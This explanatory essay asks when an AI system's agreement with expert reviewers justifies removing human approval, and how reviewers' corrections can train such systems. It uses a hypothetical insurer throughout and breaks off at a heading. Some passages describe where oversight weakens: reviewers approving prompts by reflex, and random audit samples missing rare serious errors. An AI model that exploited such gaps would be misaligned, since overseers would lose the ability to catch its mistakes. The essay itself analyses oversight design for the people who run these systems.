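# When measured agreement with expert reviewers justifies delegating a decision task to an AI system

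## What does it mean to delegate a reviewed decision task to an AI system?

A decision task is a series of similar cases that each need one answer from a short list, such as whether to approve or reject a claim, renew or refuse a prescription, or escalate or dismiss a security alert. In many organisations, an AI system now drafts the answers, and a qualified person, the expert reviewer, judges each one against the standard of the field and approves it before it takes effect. Delegating the task means letting the system's decisions take effect without an expert approving each one first.

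*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does which task that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. For example, a claims handler who signs off every payment is accountable for those payments. If the handler's sign-off is removed, accountability has to pass to someone else, in practice the organisation that removed it.

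A hypothetical insurer receives 1,000 household claims a week and approves or rejects each one. Experienced handlers decide by reading the policy, the customer's account and the evidence. Where the policy is vague, such as on how strong a wind counts as a storm, they follow the company's practice. Each claim takes a handler about six minutes, so a week's claims take 100 hours, or the full-time work of two and a half people. A wrong decision means the insurer either pays money it doesn't owe or withholds money it owes a customer. Real claims also involve deciding how much to pay, but this example leaves that out to keep the agreement rate simple. The agreement rate is the share of claims on which the system and a handler reach the same decision.

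### The stages of delegation

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice of grading automation by how much a machine may do alone to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. The car industry later adopted similar levels for driving automation. For AI agents, meaning systems that take actions as well as produce text, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. For a task with expert reviewers, the most important distinction is when the expert looks at a case relative to when the decision takes effect. Tasks usually fall into one of four stages on this basis. Promotion moves a task to a stage with less review, and demotion moves it back.

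Under **observation only**, the insurer's handlers decide all 1,000 claims as before. The system also answers each one, but no handler sees its answers. Engineers call this shadow mode, and hospitals call it a silent trial. The record holds both decisions on each claim and, later, any appeal or fraud finding that bears on which was right. This is a blind review because the hidden answers can't influence the handlers, so the measured agreement is between independent judgements. In an NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists could not see the software's output, which ruled out automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer because it is there.

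Silent trials can catch failures that earlier tests missed. *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting obstructive hydronephrosis, a blockage that makes an infant's kidney swell. On earlier data the model had an AUC of 0.90. (AUC measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones: 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.) On new patients, as they arrived, it scored 0.50, but clinicians didn't see these predictions, so no child's treatment depended on them. The team found that the new data differed from the earlier data in the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format. After the team corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

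Some silent trials don't need expert opinion. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where predictions for 1,052 admissions were stored over six months and scored against how long the children actually stayed. An insurer can rarely run this kind of test, because what happens after a rejection doesn't reliably show whether the rejection was right. The label "silent trial" also guarantees little by itself, because a review led by Adelaide University researchers found huge variation in how teams run these trials and what they measure, according to the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

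In drafting under prior review, the AI system drafts a decision on each claim before the handler opens it. The handler then approves, changes or rejects the draft, and any change or rejection counts as a correction. The record holds the draft, the final decision, the reviewer's name and, if the form has a field for one, a reason. If handlers correct 40 of 1,000 drafts, the correction rate is 4%. Their approval of the other 96% is weaker evidence of agreement than if they had reached the same decisions without seeing the drafts.

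The insurer Allianz has worked this way on real claims much like the invented ones. Its *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes Project Nemo, launched in Australia in July 2025 for claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in a power cut. Seven AI agents check the cover, the weather and signs of fraud, calculate a payment and write a summary, and a claims professional then makes the payment decision. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a system that runs scientific computing jobs. A person must still approve every job submission, and the developers keep the failures and the users' feedback as evidence for any decision to relax that rule.

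In **action under retrospective review**, the system's decision takes effect at once, and a handler reads the claim afterwards, perhaps the next day. Delegation proper starts at this stage. The handlers still spend their 100 hours, so customers get faster decisions but the insurer saves no labour. The record now contains the handlers' verdicts on decisions already in force, the reversals, and how long each error stood. If a handler finds on Tuesday that a claim approved on Monday should have been stopped, the insurer must try to recover the payment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes review before a decision takes effect as a backstop. Without it, an unreliable output is itself the failure, so the paper recommends that organisations demand more reliability from systems with more autonomy.

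**Action with sampled audits.** Handlers read a random sample, say 50 of the 1,000 claims, which takes five hours. This arrangement brings the large saving in labour, but the insurer has an expert's verdict on only one decision in twenty, though it still has a log of everything the system did. If the system makes some serious kind of mistake on 10 of the 1,000 claims, a random sample of 50 will contain none of them about 60% of the time.

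None of these stages has to be permanent. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, puts sampled audits at the fourth of its five levels, lists the evidence an agent needs for each level, and demotes the agent automatically when its measurements worsen past a threshold. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI for running computer services, calls promotion "a reversible operational decision, not a permanent property of a model". In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) require a person to authorise promotion on the record, in addition to the measured evidence.

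Cases in a single queue can be at different stages of delegation. Allianz fully automated the processing of 49.7% of its pet insurance claims in Germany in 2025, and people handled cases where the system was uncertain, according to the company's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

### Agreement, correctness and authority

The natural argument for letting an AI system decide without human review is that reviewers have repeatedly approved its decisions. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) suggests that repeated human approval of similar actions may indicate that some decisions can be safely automated. But the argument needs two further steps, which people often skip. The first is to infer that the system is correct because it agrees with the experts, and the second is to infer that it should have the authority to decide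 because it is correct.

Inferring correctness from agreement can be wrong. Suppose that during the observation stage the system and the handlers agree on 950 of the 1,000 claims. The insurer then asks a senior panel to decide all 1,000 from scratch and uses the panel's answers as the reference standard, meaning the answers treated as correct. The panel finds that the system and the handler made the same mistake on 30 of the 950. Each claim has only two possible answers, so exactly one of them must be right on each of the other 50. The panel sides with the handler on 30 of those and with the system on 20.

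| | Handler right | Handler wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | 920 | 20 |
| **System wrong** | 30 | 30 |

So the system is right on 940 claims and the handlers on 950. The 95% agreement rate did not determine either number. With the same rate, the system could have been right on all 50 disputed claims and finished five percentage points ahead of the handlers, or wrong on all 50 and finished five points behind. When a decision has two possible answers, the gap in accuracy between system and reviewer can be no larger than their rate of disagreement. High agreement therefore shows that the system is about as accurate as the handlers, but not that either is accurate. The handlers would never correct the 30 shared mistakes, because those decisions look right to them.

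An AI system's authority to act is separate from its capability. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate each AI agent on two scales, one for what it can do and one for what the company allows it to do. Capability sets only an upper limit on permission. They compare agents to employees, who may be able to do a job alone and still need a signature. The company rated one of its data engineering agents as highly capable but gave it a lower level of permission because of the risk, the difficulty of undoing its actions and the organisation's readiness. Conversely, Feng and colleagues point out that a fairly weak agent can act alone if the task is simple and tightly bounded.

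The decision to delegate should depend on more than accuracy. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task, and three matter most for the insurer: how bad an error is, whether anyone can undo it, and how easily anyone can check the result. If a system is right on 94% of spoiled-food claims and 94% of house-fire claims, the insurer could sensibly let it pay the food claims and keep handlers on the fire claims. The insurer could also let the system approve claims but never reject them. Allianz says its Australian operation takes roughly this approach, sending potential rejections of food claims to experienced handlers.

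*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that even an accurate system may not earn legitimate authority if reviewers cannot understand what it did and why, and that an organisation should never remove human approval for some kinds of action. Keeping that approval makes customers wait while handlers read, and where the system is more accurate than the handlers, their changes will make some decisions worse. Whether to accept these drawbacks is a choice about risk and responsibility that the insurer cannot settle by measuring agreement.

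### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Agents now produce decisions faster than experts can read them. Suppose a storm brings the invented insurer 10,000 claims in a week. Prior review would take 1,000 hours, a full week's work for 25 handlers, while the system could draft all the answers before most of them start work. Allianz built Nemo to handle the surges of claims that overwhelm its staff after natural disasters. Nemo's agents do their part of the work, between the customer's filing and the final human review, in less than five minutes.

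*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the general case as two cost curves. Computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automating a task, while the scarcity of experts and the delay before anyone learns how a decision turned out raise the cost of verifying it. In MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), Christian Catalini, who led the work at MIT, attributes the limit to biology because AI output costs almost nothing but the time a person needs to check it hardly shrinks. The paper predicts that economic pressure will lead firms to deploy without verifying and let hidden risks build up, rather than slow deployment for lack of reviewers.

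Reviewers can also stop checking carefully while review officially remains in place. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its users for permission before many of its actions, which meant dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Users approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate was to be expected, but Anthropic also concluded that many users were approving by reflex. In August 2026 it replaced the prompts with an automated check by default on most individual and team plans. Those users were programmers in the middle of other work and had no duty to review as claims handlers do, so the 97% figure does not carry over to an insurer. Like Anthropic, though, any organisation whose reviewers approve nearly everything has to find out whether their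 review still catches mistakes.

The idea that AI systems should earn their autonomy has wide support. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, came with a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Under the report's principle on human oversight, organisations should require human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. They can loosen approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, but should never grant greater autonomy by default. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) also makes "demonstrated reliability" a condition for moving from one stage to the next.

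This principle is hard to object to but also hard to apply, because it contains no threshold. The insurer has 950 agreements in 1,000 claims, and the principle doesn't specify whether that demonstrates reliability or whether it would take 990. Nor does it specify whether one quiet week in June counts when the storms come in November, or whether it matters that three handlers produced most of the record, or that they could see the drafts. A manager who wanted to promote the system and one who wanted to hold it back could both cite the principle. Utah has had to be more specific because it tied AI prescribing to agreement with physicians.

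Delegating the decision raises two questions, which are how the system learns the experts' standard and what evidence would justify removing the handlers' approval. The policy wording contains only part of that standard, and the rest lies in how handlers treat thousands of particular claims. An insurer will probably try to use the same corrections for both, first to train the system and then to judge whether it is ready.

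## How do experts' corrections become training data?

Suppose a customer of the invented insurer claims for a garden fence that blew down overnight. The policy covers storm damage without defining a storm. The nearest weather station recorded gusts of 44 miles an hour, and the AI system drafts a rejection because it classes that as an ordinary strong wind. A handler changes the rejection to an approval and explains in writing that the station stands in a sheltered valley, four neighbours claimed for the same night, and the company pays in such cases.

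The insurer's software saves a record of this. To be useful for training, the record needs to include the draft, the handler's decision and the reason for it, all the information the system had when it wrote the draft, the date, and the versions of the system and the policy wording. Two weeks later, another customer claims for a greenhouse after a night of similar readings. The handler's decision on the fence can influence the decision on the greenhouse, either because the software gives the system the fence claim as an example before it drafts an answer, or because the insurer's engineers may already have used the record to retrain the system.

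### What each kind of response teaches

An edit is the most informative kind of correction. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that it can serve as three kinds of training data at once. The edited version is an example of a good answer. The draft and the edited version together form a preference pair, which is two answers to the same case with a record of which one the expert preferred. The amount of editing is a rough measure of how bad the draft was. This measure is not very informative when the handler can only switch between approve and reject, but it becomes useful if the system also writes the letter to the customer.

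A rejection teaches less than a correction, unless there are only two possible answers and ruling out one leaves the other. If a handler throws away a whole letter, the record shows that the letter was bad but not what a good one would contain. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, measured this difference on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. An agent attempted each task four times and could write notes for itself after each attempt. Without notes, it succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. With notes based only on whether each attempt had succeeded, it reached 10.3%, and when it was also shown the correct sequence of actions after each failure, it reached 17.0%. The agent without notes never solved 84 of the tasks. With notes, it solved 5 of those when told only whether it had succeeded, and 22 when also given corrections. The feedback in this experiment was always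 right, which an insurer cannot expect of its handlers.

A single rating, such as three stars out of five, ranks drafts but doesn't identify what is wrong with them. Rating each quality separately helps. Weber and Taneja score each output on six qualities, including whether it invents facts and whether it gives a clear next step, so a drop in one is visible even when the others don't change.

The written reason matters because a decision alone can be explained in too many ways. A system that saw only the approved fence claim could conclude that 44 miles an hour counts as a storm, or that the company always pays for fences. *Make your LLM app a Domain Expert* (Lovejoy, 2025) gives a real example from Anterior, a company whose software reviews treatment requests for health insurers. Before approving knee surgery, the software must check for at least six weeks of unsuccessful conservative therapy.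 The record may show that physiotherapy helped somewhat, and someone has to decide whether that counts as unsuccessful. Anterior's clinicians therefore mark each answer right or wrong and, for wrong answers, record whether the software misread the record, reasoned badly about the medicine or misinterpreted the rule.

Silent acceptance is by far the most common response and the hardest to interpret. Handlers who let 960 of 1,000 drafts through may have agreed with them, found them tolerable or hardly looked. Training on accepted drafts mostly teaches a system to reproduce its existing output, including any mistakes that the handlers also make. Training only on output that has passed an explicit test may not help either. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, trained two coding models on the models' own past attempts,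 keeping only those whose code had passed its tests. The smaller model gained little if anything, and the larger one became much worse.

A correct edit can also be a bad training example if it relies on information the model didn't have. Suppose a claims handler phones a customer, learns that the roof was leaking before the storm, and changes an approval to a rejection. Unless the handler notes the call, the record shows a claim that looks valid, with "reject" as the correct answer. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in medicine. In *Actionable Feedback*, they studied notes from 30,000 patient visits that an AI product had drafted and clinicians had edited. They estimated that in more than 45% of the edited notes, the clinician had added something that nothing in the model's input supported. Many of these additions were probably true, but the model had no way to derive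 them.

### From retrieved examples to retrained models

The insurer can use its records in several ways, and mistakes are easiest to undo with retrieval. Software searches the stored corrections for cases like the new one and adds the closest matches to the model's prompt. The model doesn't change, so if the fence decision turns out to be wrong, the insurer can delete the record and it will no longer affect new cases.

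It is difficult to find cases that are alike in the way that matters. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes an agent that had to check the statistics in a research paper and retrieved an earlier success on the same paper. The earlier task had been to compare the paper's description of its data processing with its code, so the example didn't help, and the agent skipped arithmetic it should have checked. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) tested agents on tasks that look like an earlier one but where the old correction no longer applies. An existing memory system used its stored guidance harmfully at a rate of 27.6%, compared with 11.8% for the paper's own system. The greenhouse claim might be such a case if the nearby weather station stands on an exposed hill and no neighbouring property was damaged.

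Written rules state the lesson instead of showing the case, as in "when the nearest station is sheltered and several neighbours claim for the same night, treat the wind as a storm." Tablan and colleagues' agent wrote its notes in this when-then form. Handlers can read, dispute or delete such a rule, and it can apply to claims that look nothing like the original fence claim. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) described an early version of the idea, in which a model inferred a written description of each user's preferences from that user's edits. *Decision Context* (2026) adds a way of working out when each piece of guidance applies. On a benchmark built for the purpose, agents using it complied with 95% of past corrections, against 12–15% with memory systems that store facts and 34–49% with those that store procedures. These figures don't measure whether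 the corrections themselves were good.

Different kinds of corrections should be recorded in different ways. In *Encoding and automating implicit knowledge*, Kramper describes building a tool that drafts lists of required products for a construction firm's bids. Kramper turns each of the expert's corrections into a fixed rule in the code, a written judgement for the agent to read, or a test case. On the latest project, the tool's draft matched 51 of the expert's 63 final decisions, though the expert made those decisions by reviewing the draft.

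In September 2026, Meta described a much more elaborate system built for one of its compliance teams. The agent works from more than 200 text files, which record the company's positions on questions in the field, and from separate files of procedures for analysis. Experts correct the agent in conversation, and software turns each correction into a change to the files.

The first step is to work out what caused the error. Meta's engineers initially sorted corrections by their phrasing, and assumed that an expert who supplied information had found a gap in the agent's knowledge. But the phrasing was a poor guide to the cause, so they instead asked only whether the agent could have reached the right conclusion from the files it had. If so, the procedure is at fault; otherwise, some knowledge is missing. The fence claim would count as missing knowledge if no file mentioned sheltered weather stations.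 Where experts disagree with each other, people have to discuss the case.

Other agents then draft the smallest edit that would fix the problem, and a reviewing agent that sees only the proposed edit checks whether it contradicts existing positions. The system runs the original case again, and an AI judge that doesn't know what changed compares the new answer with the expert's feedback. The system also runs a set of older questions to check whether the edit broke anything else. Finally, a human expert approves the edit, and the case becomes one of the test questions.

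After six weeks of development, Meta reported that assessments took minutes instead of days, that experts rated the outputs useful "almost all the time", and that no update had made earlier answers worse. It did not report the number of cases or an agreement rate. The design largely explains the lack of regressions, since an edit that fails the older questions goes back for another attempt. Answers to questions outside the test set could still have become worse without anyone noticing.

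In supervised fine-tuning, engineers continue the model's training on examples that pair a claim with the final decision, adjusting its internal weights so that the experts' answers become more probable. The corrections can then affect later decisions without a search for the right record. To remove the fence claim's influence, however, the insurer has to return to an earlier version of the model and train it again without that claim.

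This makes bad records more harmful, as Jeong and colleagues showed. Because real edited notes aren't public, they used a language model to simulate edits to draft hospital summaries, based on what clinicians had written about 5,821 admissions. Fine-tuning three small models on the raw edits made their summaries more like the clinicians' but also added unsupported statements. One model's score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point accuracy scale. When the researchers reversed the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement with little of the loss in accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions. In eight, they found the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the original in nine.

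The check covered only ten admissions, and the filter was itself a language model. For one of the three models, its labels matched clinicians' on only 78% of the edits. For the insurer, the easier remedy is probably a field on the form where handlers note any facts that weren't in the file.

### Preference training on a single claim

Supervised fine-tuning uses the handler's answer and ignores the draft, whereas preference training uses both. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a widely used method, known as DPO. Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss, which for one preference pair is:

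$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_w}{q_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{q_l}\right]\right)$$

On the fence claim, the terms mean the following:

- The subscript $w$ marks the preferred answer, "approve", and $l$ marks the draft that the handler overruled, "reject".
- $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to these two answers after reading the claim and its documents.
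- $q_w$ and $q_l$ are the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model as it was before training.
- $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with $\sigma(0)=0.5$.
- $\beta$ controls how far training can move the model from the frozen copy.

Suppose the frozen copy gives "approve" a probability of 30% and "reject" 70%. At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Now suppose training moves the model to 60% for "approve" and 40% for "reject". The first fraction is then 2 and the second is 0.57, so their logarithms differ by 1.25. The loss falls to 0.632 if $\beta$ is 0.1 and to 0.428 if $\beta$ is 0.5.

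A pair has less effect on the model as the pair's loss falls. After this shift, the effect is 6% weaker than at the start if $\beta$ is 0.1, and 30% weaker if $\beta$ is 0.5. A high $\beta$ therefore keeps the model close to where it began, while a low $\beta$ lets a batch of corrections change it a great deal. This matters because corrections are an unrepresentative sample of claims. If 30 of the 40 corrections turned a rejection into an approval, a model could reduce its loss by approving more claims of every kind. The frozen copy limits this tendency but doesn't remove it. The 960 accepted drafts don't counteract it either, because when the draft and the final answer are the same, the two halves of the formula cancel and the pair has no effect on training.

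Misra and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on summaries and emails, using language models to simulate the users. Some users fixed everything they disliked, while others fixed only part of it each time, as a busy handler might correct a decision but leave a clumsy letter alone. The table shows how much editing new texts needed after training, relative to their length, so lower is better.

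| Task and edits used for training | No training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Both losses together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, complete edits | 0.95 | 0.54 | 1.08 | 0.21 |
| Summaries, partial edits | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Emails, complete edits | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Emails, partial edits | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Supervised fine-tuning on partially edited summaries had almost no benefit, because the model learned to imitate half-corrected texts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) only requires that the edited version be better than the draft, even if errors remain. But DPO on complete edits produced worse summaries than the model wrote before training, and the researchers noticed that their DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Neither method was better in every case, so an insurer would have to test both on its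 own records.

### Why correct the system's own drafts?

The insurer already has years of claims that handlers decided without an AI system. Researchers call such examples demonstrations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* why training on demonstrations alone, though simpler, can go badly wrong in tasks with many steps.

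If a system is trained only on experts' work, its training data cover only the situations that experts get into. Suppose a complicated claim takes 20 steps and the system errs on 1% of steps in familiar situations. If errors didn't affect later steps, it would make 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 mistakes per claim on average. But suppose it files a storm claim as a flood claim at step two. No handler ever did that, so the training data don't show how to recover, and the system may get every later step wrong too. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps, here to 20² × 0.01 = 4 per claim.

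Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the system act and records what the expert would have done in each situation it reaches. Engineers add these answers to the earlier data, retrain the system and repeat. The number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, provided the expert could recover quickly from the system's errors.

The researchers tested this on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A driver trained only on demonstrations didn't improve with more laps, because a good driver's laps are much alike and don't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In a Super Mario game, the character trained on demonstrations kept getting stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. The benefit was smaller in reading handwritten words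 letter by letter, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that task, the system's previous guess was only a small part of what it used to read the next letter.

Recent experiments with coding agents support the same conclusion, although the "expert" is a stronger AI model. Lauffer and colleagues let a model start on a software bug and had the stronger one take over partway through. A model trained on 961 of these takeovers and 961 ordinary demonstrations solved 23 more of 500 test problems than one trained on 2,000 demonstrations. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points over the best competing method. But the competing method also trained on the smaller model's own attempts, so these gains don't isolate the value of training on them.

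How far the argument applies to claims depends on what the system does. If it makes a single decision on a finished file, its mistakes don't lead it into unfamiliar situations, because its decision doesn't affect which claim comes next. Corrections then have a smaller benefit, which is to show which claims the system gets wrong. If the system investigates claims itself over many steps, the argument applies fully, but DAgger needs more than a handler's change to the final decision. The record would also have to include what the handler would have done at the step where the investigation first went wrong.

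### The Digital Apprentice's learning loop

Weber and Taneja's Digital Apprentice, proposed in June 2026, learns from corrections in two phases, the first reversible and the second permanent. In the first, the system stores corrections as preference pairs and retrieves them to guide new outputs, so a correction can take effect within hours. In the second, once enough pairs have accumulated, engineers use them for supervised fine-tuning or DPO, and reject the new model if its quality scores fall. Weber and Taneja don't specify how many pairs are enough.

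The system also generates pairs without human help. For each request, it writes several candidate answers, an AI judge ranks them, and the expert sees only the winner. The system then pairs each losing candidate with the winner. Each automatic pair gets a weight between 0.2 and 0.5, against 1.0 for a human correction, so that the judge's ranking counts for less than the expert's correction. However, the automatic pairs for a request can together outweigh the expert's single correction of the winner. At the weight of 0.35 that Weber and Taneja used, a request with five candidates yields four automatic pairs with a combined weight of 1.4.

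The pilot tested each condition on 40 to 60 prompts, and an AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. Answers based on plain retrieval from a professional's documents averaged 0.717. Choosing the best of several candidates raised the average to 0.780, and converting the documents into structured guidance on the professional's method and style raised it to 0.957. The score fell to 0.930 on prompts about a new topic, but a different way of combining candidates restored it.

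Weber and Taneja present the pilot as an illustration and report no confidence intervals or significance tests. The judge that ranked the candidates also supplied the scores, so picking the best of several would raise the average score even if all the candidates were equally good. More importantly for the insurer, neither comparison varied the number of human corrections, so the pilot did not test the central idea that accumulated corrections make the system better. It does suggest that a professional's documents are worth organising.

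### Keeping training cases out of the test

Suppose the insurer trains its system on the 1,000 reviewed claims, including the 40 corrections, and then runs the new version on the same claims. It might now agree with the handlers on all 1,000, but it could have done so by memorising the 40 corrected answers, and it could still get 40 of next week's claims wrong. The same problem is easier to see with retrieval, because the system would look up the fence claim and find the handler's answer to that same claim.

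Several of the encouraging results about corrections have this limitation to some degree. Tablan and colleagues' agent met the same 97 tasks four times, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure performance on new kinds of task. Meta's replay of a corrected case shows that the fix works on that case. Lovejoy reports that Anterior's score on approval decisions rose from 95.73% to 99.24% over eight weeks with one customer, without giving the number of cases or saying whether they were separate from those the team had been working on. (The score is F1, which falls both when the system approves wrongly and when it misses a case it should have approved.)

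Testing on a random tenth of the claims can be too easy, because claims can share an answer. If the fence claim and three of the neighbours' claims are in the training data, the fourth neighbour's claim is an easy test. Jeong and colleagues kept all of a patient's admissions together when they split the training data from the test data, and an insurer could do the same with all the claims from a storm. Li and colleagues held back 100 of their 2,438 coding tasks and also tested their models on a separate benchmark.

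A test set becomes a less reliable measure when engineers use it to choose between versions of a system, even if they never train on it. If they try ten versions on the same 500 claims and keep the best, they partly select for luck. Ten versions that each truly agree with handlers 95% of the time would have a best score of about 96.5% if their errors were independent, and somewhat less if the versions were similar. Engineers should choose the version on one set of claims and measure its agreement on another.

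A claim can serve first as a test and later as training data. It is a fair test when the system first drafts an answer to it, provided that nothing closely related is already in the training data. After recording the result, the insurer can use the claim for training, but the claim is then no longer a fair test of any later version. A system that absorbs corrections every few hours changes slightly each day, so a month's agreement rate is an average over many versions. To measure the version it plans to delegate to, the insurer has to freeze the model, the written rules and the stored examples together, then score that version on claims that arrive afterwards. At 40 corrections a week, a two-month test would delay the use of more than 300 corrections.

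## Whose standard do the corrections encode?

On another day the same handler might have let the fence rejection stand, and a colleague might not have questioned it at all. The insurer's software saves whichever answer the handler gives, and the system learns that answer as the company's standard. Before the insurer trains the system on its handlers' corrections, it needs to know how consistently they agree with each other, and how consistently each handler makes the same decision when given the same claim again.

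Experts at the same insurer can differ a great deal when judging identical cases. *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a strategy+business review of the book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an audit of one insurance company. The median difference was 43% between claims adjusters' payouts on identical claims and 55% between underwriters' prices for identical policies. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 executives from various industries how much they expected expert judgements to vary, the median answer was 10%. These figures concern amounts of money, so they don't give a disagreement rate for approving or rejecting claims.

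Some of this variation arises because some people are stricter than their colleagues on every case, and some because people react differently to a particular case. The rest comes from people contradicting themselves. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time on samples with atypical cells. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were less consistent than strong ones, so the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones. The insurer could do something similar by having handlers mark the corrections they are sure of.

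### What experts know but can't explain

If the insurer instead asked its best handlers to write the standard down, their account would probably have gaps. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing*, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." Medical students can learn a list of symptoms from a textbook, but they learn to recognise the disease by practising on patients under a teacher. The same is true of some clerical work. According to *Opinion Corner* (2026), the blog of an academic who spent a sabbatical building software for coding invoices, the knowledge that matters most for coding an invoice almost never appears on it.

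People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Polanyi describes an experiment in which people were briefly shown nonsense syllables, some followed by an electric shock. The participants came to anticipate the shock when they saw the syllables that preceded it, but named the wrong ones when asked. A handler may likewise write "four neighbours claimed for the same night" when a photograph of the snapped posts decided the claim. The written reason is still useful, but the insurer shouldn't assume that it is complete.

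Writers disagree about how much of this knowledge anyone can recover. Polanyi thought people could recover some of it, since they can often observe the relevant details once someone has pointed them out. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that if-then rules can never capture expert skill, because the things an expert responds to all affect each other continuously. That argument is more convincing for riding a bicycle than for deciding a claim from a file of documents. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) proposes having a language model infer the unstated reasoning from examples of what experts did. But, as Weber and Taneja acknowledge, many different methods fit any limited set of observed decisions. The insurer could treat the model's explanation as a guess and test it on claims where rival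 explanations imply different decisions, such as a claim where the weather station is sheltered but no neighbours have claimed.

### Why two experts disagree

When two handlers give different answers to the same claim, the right response depends on the cause.

| Cause | Example on the fence claim | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One handler misreads 44 miles an hour as 64 | Correct the label |
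| Missing information | One handler knows about the neighbours' claims and the other doesn't | Add the facts to the file and decide again |
| Unclear rule | The policy doesn't define a storm | Write a better rule and recheck earlier claims |
| Difference of judgement | Both know the same facts and rule, but one gives customers more benefit of the doubt | Keep both answers for training, and have someone with authority choose for the customer |

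Mistaking one cause of disagreement for another wastes effort or does harm. If the policy is unclear, collecting another thousand decisions mostly gives the insurer more examples of the confusion. If the handlers lacked a fact, the majority answer is still a guess, and taking a vote only makes it look well supported.

OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of how well AI models answer health questions, provides some of the best evidence on how much each cause matters. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese counterpart, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Physicians also judged whether AI answers met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements. They came from 186 physicians and covered 29,511 cases, each a combination of a conversation, an answer and a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of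 the cases.

Hardly any of this disagreement came from a few unusually strict or lenient physicians. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and leaving out the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% was particular to the case or came from physicians' own inconsistency, and the two can't be separated because no physician judged the same case twice.

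Physicians disagreed more often when a question was incomplete or unclear. Another group of HealthBench labels, which physicians had agreed on separately, records whether each question was uncertain and why. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed on 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty.

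These findings do not show that experts rarely have legitimate differences. The labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The physicians were also judging whether an answer met a criterion, which can be easy even when the medicine is hard. Two physicians can agree that an answer admits uncertainty but disagree on what to prescribe. Claims handlers have to make the decision itself, so their differences of judgement probably matter more. Still, it is sensible to try completing the file first, because this takes little effort and does not require anyone to settle whose judgement is right.

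### Double review and adjudication

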